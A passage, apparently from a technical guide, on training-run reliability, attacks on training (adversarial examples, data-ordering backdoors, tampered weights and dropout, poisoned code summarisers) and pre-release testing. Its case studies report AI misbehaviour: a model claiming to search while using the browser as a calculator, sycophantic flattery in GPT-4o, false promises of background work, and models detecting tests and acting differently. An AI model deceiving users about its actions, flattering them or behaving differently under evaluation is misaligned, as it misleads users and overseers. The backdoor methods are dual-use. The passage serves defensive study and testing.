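The simplest remedy is to use FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs, as Qi, Liu and colleagues proposed. If the errors in the table shrank by a factor of eight, as FP16's rounding errors do, the typical disagreement for random errors over 10,000 tokens would fall from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.13. But FP16 has a narrower range, which brings back the need for loss scaling and the danger of overflow. FP16 also can't remove differences that don't come from rounding. For example, if the generation program uses a quantised copy of the model to save time, the two programs are running different weights.

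Importance weights correct the gradient instead of the probabilities. The software multiplies each token's contribution by π_train/π_gen, so a token that appears 20% too often counts for correspondingly less. In principle, exact weights remove the bias. The difficulty is that a rare token can get a very large weight and dominate the update. For whole answers, the weight is the product of all the token ratios. If its logarithm varies roughly normally with a standard deviation of σ, the weighted answers carry as much information as this share of unweighted ones:

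```
effective share ≈ e^(−σ²)
```

At σ = 0.3, the share is 91%. It falls to 37% at σ = 1, the table's typical value for 10,000 tokens, and to less than 2% at σ = 2. Weighting each token separately avoids these very large products, but it corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely each program was to produce the text before it.

A common compromise limits each weight to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 in the training software and 0.01 in the generation software. Its exact weight is 2, but with c at 0.5 it gets 1.5 and counts as if its probability were 0.015. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* shows that the remaining bias comes only from tokens whose exact weight is outside this range. A wider range leaves less bias and more noise, and setting c to zero turns off the correction.

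Engineers can also lower the learning rate as training becomes unstable. This can help prevent collapse if large, noisy steps cause the damage or drive the weights into a region where the two programs disagree more. It doesn't correct the bias, because the programs disagree just as much at any given set of weights and the bias in each gradient is unchanged. With half the learning rate and twice as many steps, a constant bias would move the weights just as far.

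| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | Makes rounding differences smaller | Narrow range; other differences remain |
| Exact importance weights | Remove the bias in the gradient | A few large weights can dominate |
| Limited importance weights | Reduce the bias with less noise | Some bias remains |
| Lower learning rate | Limits the effect of each update | The bias in the gradient remains |

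The three approaches can be combined because they act at different points. To find out which one a run needs, engineers can compare it with a mismatch-free reference, in which generation and training use the same calculations and return bit-identical probabilities. The reference will probably be slower, so engineers may have to use a small model. If, over several seeds, the ordinary run collapses and the reference doesn't, the mismatch is the likely cause. If both collapse, correcting the mismatch won't solve the problem, and the reward, the advantage formula or the learning rate needs attention first.

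The mismatch is easy to measure during a full run. Before each update, the training software can score the tokens that the generation software just produced, while both still have the same weights. Engineers should log the average signed difference in log-probability and its spread. They should also record the share of tokens outside the clipping limits, separately for rare and common tokens, because most tokens in a typical answer are easy to predict and a combined figure would hide errors in the rare ones.

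## Protecting the training run and the model from attackers

Attackers can exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind, or plant new ones during training. Ordinary settings can produce a model that misclassifies slightly altered images or repeats private text, and anyone who can use the model may discover these weaknesses. Planting a weakness requires some control over the training run. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Held-out test data rarely contains the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can still pass the test.

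| Attack | Source of the weakness | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer-based | Ordinary training | Similar models to practise on, and a way to send the target an input |
| Query-based | Ordinary training | The target's answers to many inputs |
| Text extraction | Repeated text in the data | The model's output |
| Data ordering | Planted | Control of the software or storage that supplies the batches |
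| Altered initial weights | Planted | Control of the weights before the first step |
| Tampered randomness | Planted | Control of the random-number generator or the code that uses it |

### Adversarial images and the learning rate

An adversarial example is an input changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate such a change from the gradient. An attacker without them can use a transfer-based or query-based attack. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds the example on substitute models and relies on the target making the same mistake. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends altered inputs to the target and uses each output to choose the next alteration.

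Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured how training settings affect transfer and query attacks. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SGD and attacked 1,000 test images. The transfer attack used ten substitute models trained with default settings, and the query attack was limited to 500 queries. The table gives results for a single model. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the attack fails.

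| Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Across all the experiments, lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and higher ones improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 percentage points. These figures match the results for groups of three models, each trained on a separate part of the data, whose outputs were averaged together. The robust accuracy of these groups ranged from 2% to 66% against transfer attacks and from 20% to 48% against query attacks.

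The protection against transfer attacks lowers ordinary accuracy, by 12 points in the table. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy from 11% to 21% but reduced ordinary accuracy from 69% to 56%.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite effects to smoothness, meaning how gradually the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. High learning rates rule out narrow solutions, and models in wide valleys also tend to respond more smoothly to their inputs. For a query attack, the smallest change that can fool the model is at least:

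```
c/G − 2·σ·c²/G³
```

Here c is the increase in loss the attacker needs, G is the size of the gradient with respect to the image, and σ is the curvature, which is low for a smooth model. If c is 0.1 and G is 1, the minimum change is 0.08 when σ is 1 but only 0.02 when σ is 4. A less smooth model can therefore have mistakes much closer to the original image, and an attacker can find them by querying the model.

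Smoothness can help transfer attacks. Smooth models tend to respond to the same input changes, so an example that fools a smooth substitute often fools the target too. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of target models with those of a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates. It approached zero for those trained at low rates, so the substitute's gradient no longer gave a useful direction for the attack.

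The paper's formal argument is weaker than this measurement, because its upper limit on transfer rises as the target becomes less smooth, unless the gradients also become less similar. The results may also depend on the attacker using default settings. An attacker who guessed that the target was trained at a low learning rate could train the substitutes the same way.

To defend against both attacks, they searched 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. The best single model had an ordinary accuracy of 87%, with robust accuracies of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. In their earlier experiments, the averages across settings were 92% for ordinary accuracy, 8% against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks. Tuning therefore helped greatly against transfer attacks, but the two-point gain against query attacks could easily be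 noise. A group of five models trained on separate data had the same ordinary accuracy as the best single model and did better against both attacks, with robust accuracies of 62% against transfer attacks and 44% against query attacks.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, still beat the tuned single model by 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against queries. But it takes up to 40 GPU-hours per model, so tuning is a partial defence that needs less compute. A company that runs its model as a service can limit the number of queries, but it can't stop anyone from training substitute models. This is a reason to choose a lower learning rate, although that can also make the model rely more on shortcuts.

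### How repeated text becomes extractable

A passage is extractable if an attacker can get the model to reproduce it word for word, for example by supplying the words that come before it. Each time a passage appears in training, the update makes the model more likely to produce its tokens in that order. The probability of the whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so a small increase in each one can raise it a lot. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model produces the passage about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 61% of the time at 99% per token.

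Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. This rise is much steeper than the logarithmic one in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, partly because the two papers used different methods. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a sequence appeared in freely generated text, while the other team gave models the start of a passage and checked whether they completed it. Once a model completes a passage every time, more copies in the training data can't raise the second measure.

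The main defence is to remove duplicates before training. Exact matching misses copies with small differences, such as the same letter with a new date. Removing duplicates beforehand also doesn't prevent repeats that arise during the run. If a passage appears in ten documents, the model trains on it 40 times over four epochs, and more often if the data loader restarts from the beginning after a crash.

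Engineers can test the finished model for memorisation by giving it the beginnings of passages that appear a known number of times in the training data. They should also test it on similar passages from outside the training data, because a model can complete a common phrase without having memorised a particular document.

### Planting a backdoor through the order of clean data

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can also plant one by choosing which examples the model sees and when, without altering any image or label. The attacker must control something that delivers the data, such as the shuffling code, the operating system or the storage.

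The attack works because an update depends only on the combined gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same gradient. Suppose a model has two weights and a poisoned example would give a gradient of (3, 1). Two clean examples with gradients of (4, 0) and (2, 2) also average to (3, 1), so training on them together changes the weights in the same way. Real models have far more weights, and the attacker can only approximate the desired gradient.

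Shumailov and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10. The trigger was a flag-like pattern covering the whole image. The table shows results for a batch size of 32, with the standard deviation across target classes in brackets.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Trigger images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.6% | 10.9% (1.5) |
| Trigger added to training images | 73.3% | 99.7% (0.2) |
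| Chosen clean images, with access to the model | 78.5% | 91.0% (13.0) |
| Chosen clean images, with only a substitute model | 80.2% | 56.3% (19.6) |

With only a substitute model, the attack succeeded most often at a batch size of 128, where it worked 68% of the time. With or without access to the real model, accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to normal, so a held-out test would have missed the backdoor. The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With a pattern of nine white lines and a batch size of 32, it was 34% with access to the model and 18% without, compared with about 11% when there was no attack.

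The team also used data order to sabotage training. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 75.6% to between 51% and 54% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The same attack had almost no effect on a small news-article classifier. Moving examples between batches reduced the image models to near-random guessing. Any ordinary test would reveal such damage, so sabotage is harder to hide than the backdoor.

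### Later evidence and the problem of scale

Later studies support parts of the idea. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) matches gradients by controlling the random changes that training software makes to images, and finds this much more efficient than searching for suitable clean batches. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses mathematically why hostile shuffling slows training, for problems in which one set of variables minimises a quantity that another maximises. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, lists TOGA, a newer backdoor attack based on ordering clean data.

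Other results suggest that reordering training data has a limited effect. In *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), placing 100 chosen examples at the start of training lowered a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 95.93% to 95.04% after five epochs. The team ran each condition only once, so part of the gap may be ordinary variation. Adding 200 artificial examples instead lowered accuracy to about 86% to 88% in most tests, which suggests that an attacker who can add data has little reason to rely on reordering.

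Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, tried to use data order to steer one model towards the exact final weights of another. No single training image moved the model closer, either at the start or after 200 epochs. A batch gradient is an average over examples, so no batch would have moved it closer either. An attacker who chooses the data order can plant a behaviour without having full control over the weights.

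None of these results shows that the backdoor attack works on a large language model. It would probably be impractical in pretraining, because the attacker would have to compare gradients across billions of weights, and checking 100 candidate batches takes roughly 100 times the gradient computation of one normal step. Large batches may also make matching harder. When the attacker had access to the model, success fell from 91% at a batch size of 32 to 69% at 128, and the K2 Team's batches held about 20 million tokens. However, Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset helps the attacker by offering more clean examples to choose from.

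Fine-tuning is a more plausible target because it uses smaller batches and often repeats the data. An attacker may not need to match gradients, since the most recent batches alone can shift accuracy for a small group.

Batch size also affects backdoors planted with altered data. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) studies models that describe what code does. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at a batch size of 1 but less than 5% of the time at 32. A poisoned example determines the whole update in a batch of one, but usually contributes only 1/32 of the gradient in a batch of 32. The models' general performance also declined with larger batches, so some of the protection may have come from the models learning less.

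### Tampering with initial weights and random numbers

An attacker can sabotage a training run before it starts by rearranging the initial weights. The values stay the same, so their average and spread look normal. The attack targets networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If the rearrangement concentrates negative weights in the right places, many units output zero for almost every example and receive no gradient, so training can't repair them.

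*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) reports that this rearrangement kept accuracy on handwritten digits at 50% or below, instead of the usual level of over 98%. On a set of clothing images, accuracy fell from over 90% to around 50%. The loss curve looked normal, but an engineer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the failure. The attack is therefore more dangerous on a new task, where nobody knows how well a good model would do. These results come from small networks. Many language models use smoother units that pass some gradient for negative inputs, so the rearrangement may harm them less.

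An attacker who tampers with randomness during the run can leave a subtler defect. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, changed which units dropout disabled while keeping the expected number the same. They trained a VGG-16 model on CIFAR-100 and targeted one of its 100 classes. The precision for that class, the share of images given this label that belong to it, fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy stayed within its normal range. A content filter with this defect could label many harmful images as harmless.

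The attacker must know the training labels and control the dropout code, for example through a compromised library or a dishonest employee at a cloud provider. Checking the inputs and outputs of each operation doesn't reveal the attack, because any particular choice of units to drop could have occurred by chance. Measuring precision and recall for every class can reveal the damage. Runs without dropout aren't exposed.

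Standard tests of randomness are not enough either. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson altered one bit in every 64 produced by a widely used generator, and it still passed the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers then used the altered generator in randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how large a change the model can withstand. The estimates were wrong by a factor of up to 81. The experiment tested finished models, so it doesn't show that the same generator would damage training.

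### What each defence leaves uncovered

Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show the source of the randomness they used to select their data. The table lists four ways to make a run easier to check.

| Defence | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Committed data order | Examples that arrive out of order, repeat or go missing | A harmful order chosen before the commitment |
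| Verified random seed | Initial weights or shuffles that don't follow from the seed | A harmful seed chosen from many candidates |
| Signed logs and checkpoints | Changes made after signing | False records made before signing |
| Replay of sampled steps | Updates that the logged inputs don't produce | Other steps, and faults shared by both runs |

The team can commit to a data order by listing every example in order before training and giving a fingerprint of the list to someone outside the project. Any later change to the list would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint should cover the contents of the examples as well as their identifiers. During the run, the software should log the examples that reach the model, because a compromised data loader could report the planned order but deliver a different one.

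A second team can verify a seed by regenerating the initial weights and data order on a separate machine with a clean copy of the software. This would expose rearranged weights even if their average and spread look normal. It doesn't stop an insider from fine-tuning with many seeds and keeping one that disadvantages a particular group. The team can prevent this by freezing the code and data first, then deriving the seed from a number nobody involved controls, such as a future public lottery draw.

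A signature on a checkpoint shows that nobody has altered the file since the key holder signed it. If the training machines hold the signing key, an attacker who controls those machines can sign false records. Timestamps from an outside service make it harder to rewrite the run's records later.

Replay tests the calculations themselves. In the method that Fang and colleagues examined, the trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data it used. A verifier starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result if:

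```
distance between saved and repeated weights < δ
```

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines, but an attacker can exploit it. Fang and colleagues created a false training history from steps smaller than δ, and it passed even when the verifier checked every step. The attack was designed to claim a model the attacker hadn't trained, but someone could hide a small harmful change in the same way. Deterministic software on identical GPUs should let the verifier require an exact match.

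Which steps the verifier checks also matters. When it checked only the five largest updates in each epoch, the researchers made five genuine large updates and falsified the rest. Choosing steps at random after the trainer submits the log prevents this trick but can still miss a brief attack. If an attacker tampers with ten steps out of 100,000 and the verifier replays 1,000 at random, the chance of checking at least one of the ten is about 10%.

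Replay alone also can't detect a data-ordering attack, because the clean examples the attacker chose do produce the logged update. Comparing the logged examples with the committed order can expose the attack, and the team can do this on every step because it requires no retraining.

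## Testing before release and tracing faults that users find

A finished model can contain any of the defects described so far, and release tests are the last chance to find them before users do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions a day. Some defects will therefore appear only after release, and the team then has to trace a user's complaint back to its cause in training.

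### How many tests a rare fault needs

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of replies, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 replies, a team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. The same fault appears about 1,000 times in 10 million replies. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs about 30,000 tests, or about 3/p for a fault that occurs with probability p in each reply.

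The formula also applies to training runs, because an underspecified recipe can produce a bad model with some seeds. If one seed in 20 is bad, a team that does three runs has an 86% chance of missing the problem, and it would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Hardly anyone can afford 59 runs of a large model, so a team has to test the particular model it will release, even if earlier models from the same recipe were fine.

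A team can learn more from each request by sampling many replies to it. A model that refuses a harmful request in one test may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, p, for every request in a test set and use the highest values to forecast the worst request in a much larger set. They found that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest requests rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this hypothetical example, the factor is two thirds:

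| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one triggers the fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a team, but not to certify a model as safe. The forecast depends on only the ten riskiest test requests and assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as those in the test.

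### Four checks before release

The checks below build on one another, so a team should run them in this order:

1. Break the results down by group, such as language, type of request or the people affected, and compare each group's score with the previous model's.
2. Repeat the tests under changed conditions, such as images from a new camera, much longer conversations or requests with a harmless instruction added.
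3. Run the same tests on earlier checkpoints, including the last one from each training stage, and investigate any behaviour that changed unexpectedly between stages.
4. Quantise the model as planned, load it on the software and chips that will serve users, and repeat the tests there.

A fault in the open model OLMo 2 shows why it helps to vary test prompts and test earlier checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, sent the model 120 harmful requests, each with a harmless formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit, and sampled 100 replies to each. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost never complied. After preference tuning (DPO), it complied 7.6% of the time, though it still refused nearly all the same requests without the added instruction. Safety tests usually send harmful requests on their own, so they would have missed this fault. Comparing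 the two checkpoints shows that preference tuning introduced it.

The last check matters because serving software can add faults that are not in the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in its Claude service. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests among servers. About 30% of users of Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

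The third fault was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. Parts of the software that should have agreed on the most likely next token used different number formats, BF16 and FP32, so that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. The bug gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

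When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can serve the model with their own software. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports widespread differences between Moonshot's service and those of other hosts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a check that a customer can run on a host without access to the weights. The customer sends the host a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's service, looking at how the replies end and which tools the model calls.

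### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Handwritten tests mostly cover faults somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader approach. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write its own. Another model then searches the new replies for faults and counts any it finds.

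*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared such forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so seven times. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, and the replay method was more accurate for only 11 of 20 behaviours. The replay method has an advantage when a new model differs from the old one.

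One of these behaviours came from a training fault. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling the user it was searching. OpenAI, in a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI says that replaying conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. However, the method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for this same behaviour. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

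Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replaying also can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare but serious faults still need tests designed to provoke them.

Models are also less likely to detect a test that uses replayed conversations. They can often detect other tests, and may behave differently when they do. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional test examples.

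### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless defect in the company's models, which had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score or training metric had pointed to a problem. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

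Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI split the replies by the personality that users had selected. An option called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per reply, that makes mentions about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

```
(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78
```

The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared the rewards given during reinforcement learning to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those given to answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Over many updates, an algorithm such as GRPO can turn even a small preference like this into a habit.

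OpenAI then had to explain why goblins also appeared in replies without the Nerdy personality. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but every update changed weights that the model uses for all its answers. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can pass the habit on to the next model.

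That probably explains why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and the fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

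The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial. A training run identical except for lacking that reward would have shown how much of the habit it caused, but OpenAI does not report one.

### How GPT-4o passed its tests and failed in use

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update with a more serious defect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

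The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the test results.

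The A/B test was unlikely to expose this fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of signal that probably helped cause the fault. If people like flattery, rewarding a model based on their ratings makes it more flattering, and it then scores better on a test based on their ratings. Testing with more users would have measured the same misleading result more precisely. A release test needs at least one measure that the training process did not reward. Here, that could have been a set of conversations in which the user is wrong and the model should disagree.

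In both the GPT-4o and goblin cases, a reward taught the model something its developers didn't intend. A single mention of a goblin seems harmless, so the habit lasted for months and became obvious only when OpenAI counted words across many replies. By contrast, GPT-4o's sycophancy was clear within three days of the rollout starting, although no existing score measured it. Since then, OpenAI has said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

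### Auditing what the reward code receives

The program that calculates rewards can also receive the wrong input. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, the reward code had access to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Developers often keep this text out of the reward because a model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing. The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, in office tasks and in a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much it changed the models' reasoning.

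Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the error. The arithmetic supports this. It also shows why the same audit would probably have missed an earlier error, which Redwood says affected less than 0.01% of samples:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random inputs all miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
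|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.024%, or about once in 4,000 audits | 36 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

The audit works only if the person reading the inputs knows that the reasoning text shouldn't be there. Random sampling is inefficient when the fault is in the code for one type of task. If that code exposes the reasoning text in every episode, reading one input from each type of task is enough to find it. The earlier error was concentrated near the end of training, where it may have had more influence on the finished model, so an audit should also sample the final steps separately.

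Redwood suggests an automatic check that could cover far more episodes. Software changes only the reasoning text in a saved episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes more than it does when the software rescores the original text, the reward code is probably reading the reasoning. The same method works for anything else that shouldn't affect the reward, such as the user's name.

### Finding unknown faults from users' reactions

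Once a model is in use, people react to its mistakes, sometimes without realising that it made one. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. A language model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Software then groups similar diagnoses so that people can see recurring problems.

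In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows. The user discovered the mistake only after running the macro and losing data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A test that examined each reply alone could easily have missed both problems.

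Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. This makes worsening mood a useful but imprecise signal. If 1% of other conversations broke a rule, only about 2% of the flagged ones would, so the method relies mainly on the judge to identify real faults. Sheahan compared several judges with human experts and found that more capable models detected faults more accurately. In a further check, the method reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions on what to look for.

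This approach will tend to miss faults that users enjoy. A flattered user may become happier during a conversation, so the GPT-4o update might have produced fewer flags in some conversations where it did harm. A team therefore also needs a random sample of conversations in which nobody seemed upset. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for inspection. Training on it directly could reward the same kind of flattery.

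### Locating the cause

The team should first turn the complaint into a repeatable test, with fixed prompts and enough replies to measure the fault's rate. Running this test on the original weights with simple, trusted software shows whether the fault is in the model or in the service around it. If the fault disappears, the team should examine quantisation, the serving software and the system prompt before looking at training.

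If the fault is in the weights, bisection can find when it appeared. The team tests a checkpoint halfway between a clean one and a faulty one, then repeats the process in the half of the run where the fault appeared. With 64 checkpoints, six tests are enough. Each test must include many replies, because a false clean result sends the search into the wrong half. If the fault occurs in 1% of replies, a test of 100 replies misses it 37% of the time, while a test of 500 misses it less than 1% of the time.

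Bisection is reliable only if the fault appeared once and stayed. For a habit that grows gradually, like the goblins, the team has to choose the rate at which it counts as a fault. Some faults disappear and return, so the team should also test a few checkpoints on either side of the result. Pretraining checkpoints can't yet answer requests like a finished chat model, so the team has to give each one the same short fine-tuning before testing it.

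Knowing when a fault appeared narrows the possible causes to whatever changed around then, such as the data, the learning rate, a library version or a restart. The team then retrains from the last checkpoint without the fault, changing one thing at a time. It should also repeat the run with nothing changed, because if the fault doesn't return, the original cause may have been a hardware error or chance. Training each version with several random seeds helps to show whether a change fixed the fault or the fault was absent by chance.

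Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that act together, as OpenAI suspects some did in GPT-4o. To find these, the team can add each change on its own to the old recipe, and also remove each on its own from the new one. If removing either of two changes fixes the fault, but neither causes it alone, the two cause it together.

Training data can contain hundreds of thousands of suspects, too many to remove one at a time. Xiao and Aranguri therefore ranked all 378,341 preference pairs that OLMo 2 had trained on. They fed harmful and harmless replies to the same requests through the checkpoint from before preference tuning, and recorded the activations in one layer. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair:

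```
v = activations for harmful reply − activations for harmless reply
d = activations for preferred answer − activations for rejected answer
score = (v · d) / (|v| · |d|)
```

The team averaged v over 150 requests that triggered the fault. A score near 1 means that the training pair pushed the model toward the fault. Many of the highest-scoring pairs had reversed labels, which marked an answer that complied with a harmful request as preferable to one that refused. To test whether these pairs caused the fault, they changed 30,000 of them and repeated the preference tuning.

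| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful replies | Score on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0% |
| Remove the highest-scoring pairs | 2.9% | 72.9% |
| Swap the labels of random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5% |
| Swap the labels of the highest-scoring pairs | 1.7% | 68.2% |

Swapping random labels, as a control, also reduced harmful replies, so part of the benefit of swapping doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the mathematics score. Removing the highest-scoring pairs avoided that loss and is probably the better repair. Random removals of different sizes gave harmful-reply rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point could be random variation between runs.

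Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30, excluding the retraining, but the ranking may not apply to a team's other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ranked harmful fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence and also checked the rankings by retraining. The rankings worked best on the model that had produced them and only partly carried over to other models.

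Changing one thing at a time also works outside training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that together looked like a general decline in the company's coding tool. They affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. One change, an instruction to keep replies short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Another fault was hard to reproduce because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

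### When to patch, roll back or retrain

A team can protect users before it knows what caused a fault. The best response depends on how much harm the fault does, whether an earlier version is free of it, and whether the cause is in the weights.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
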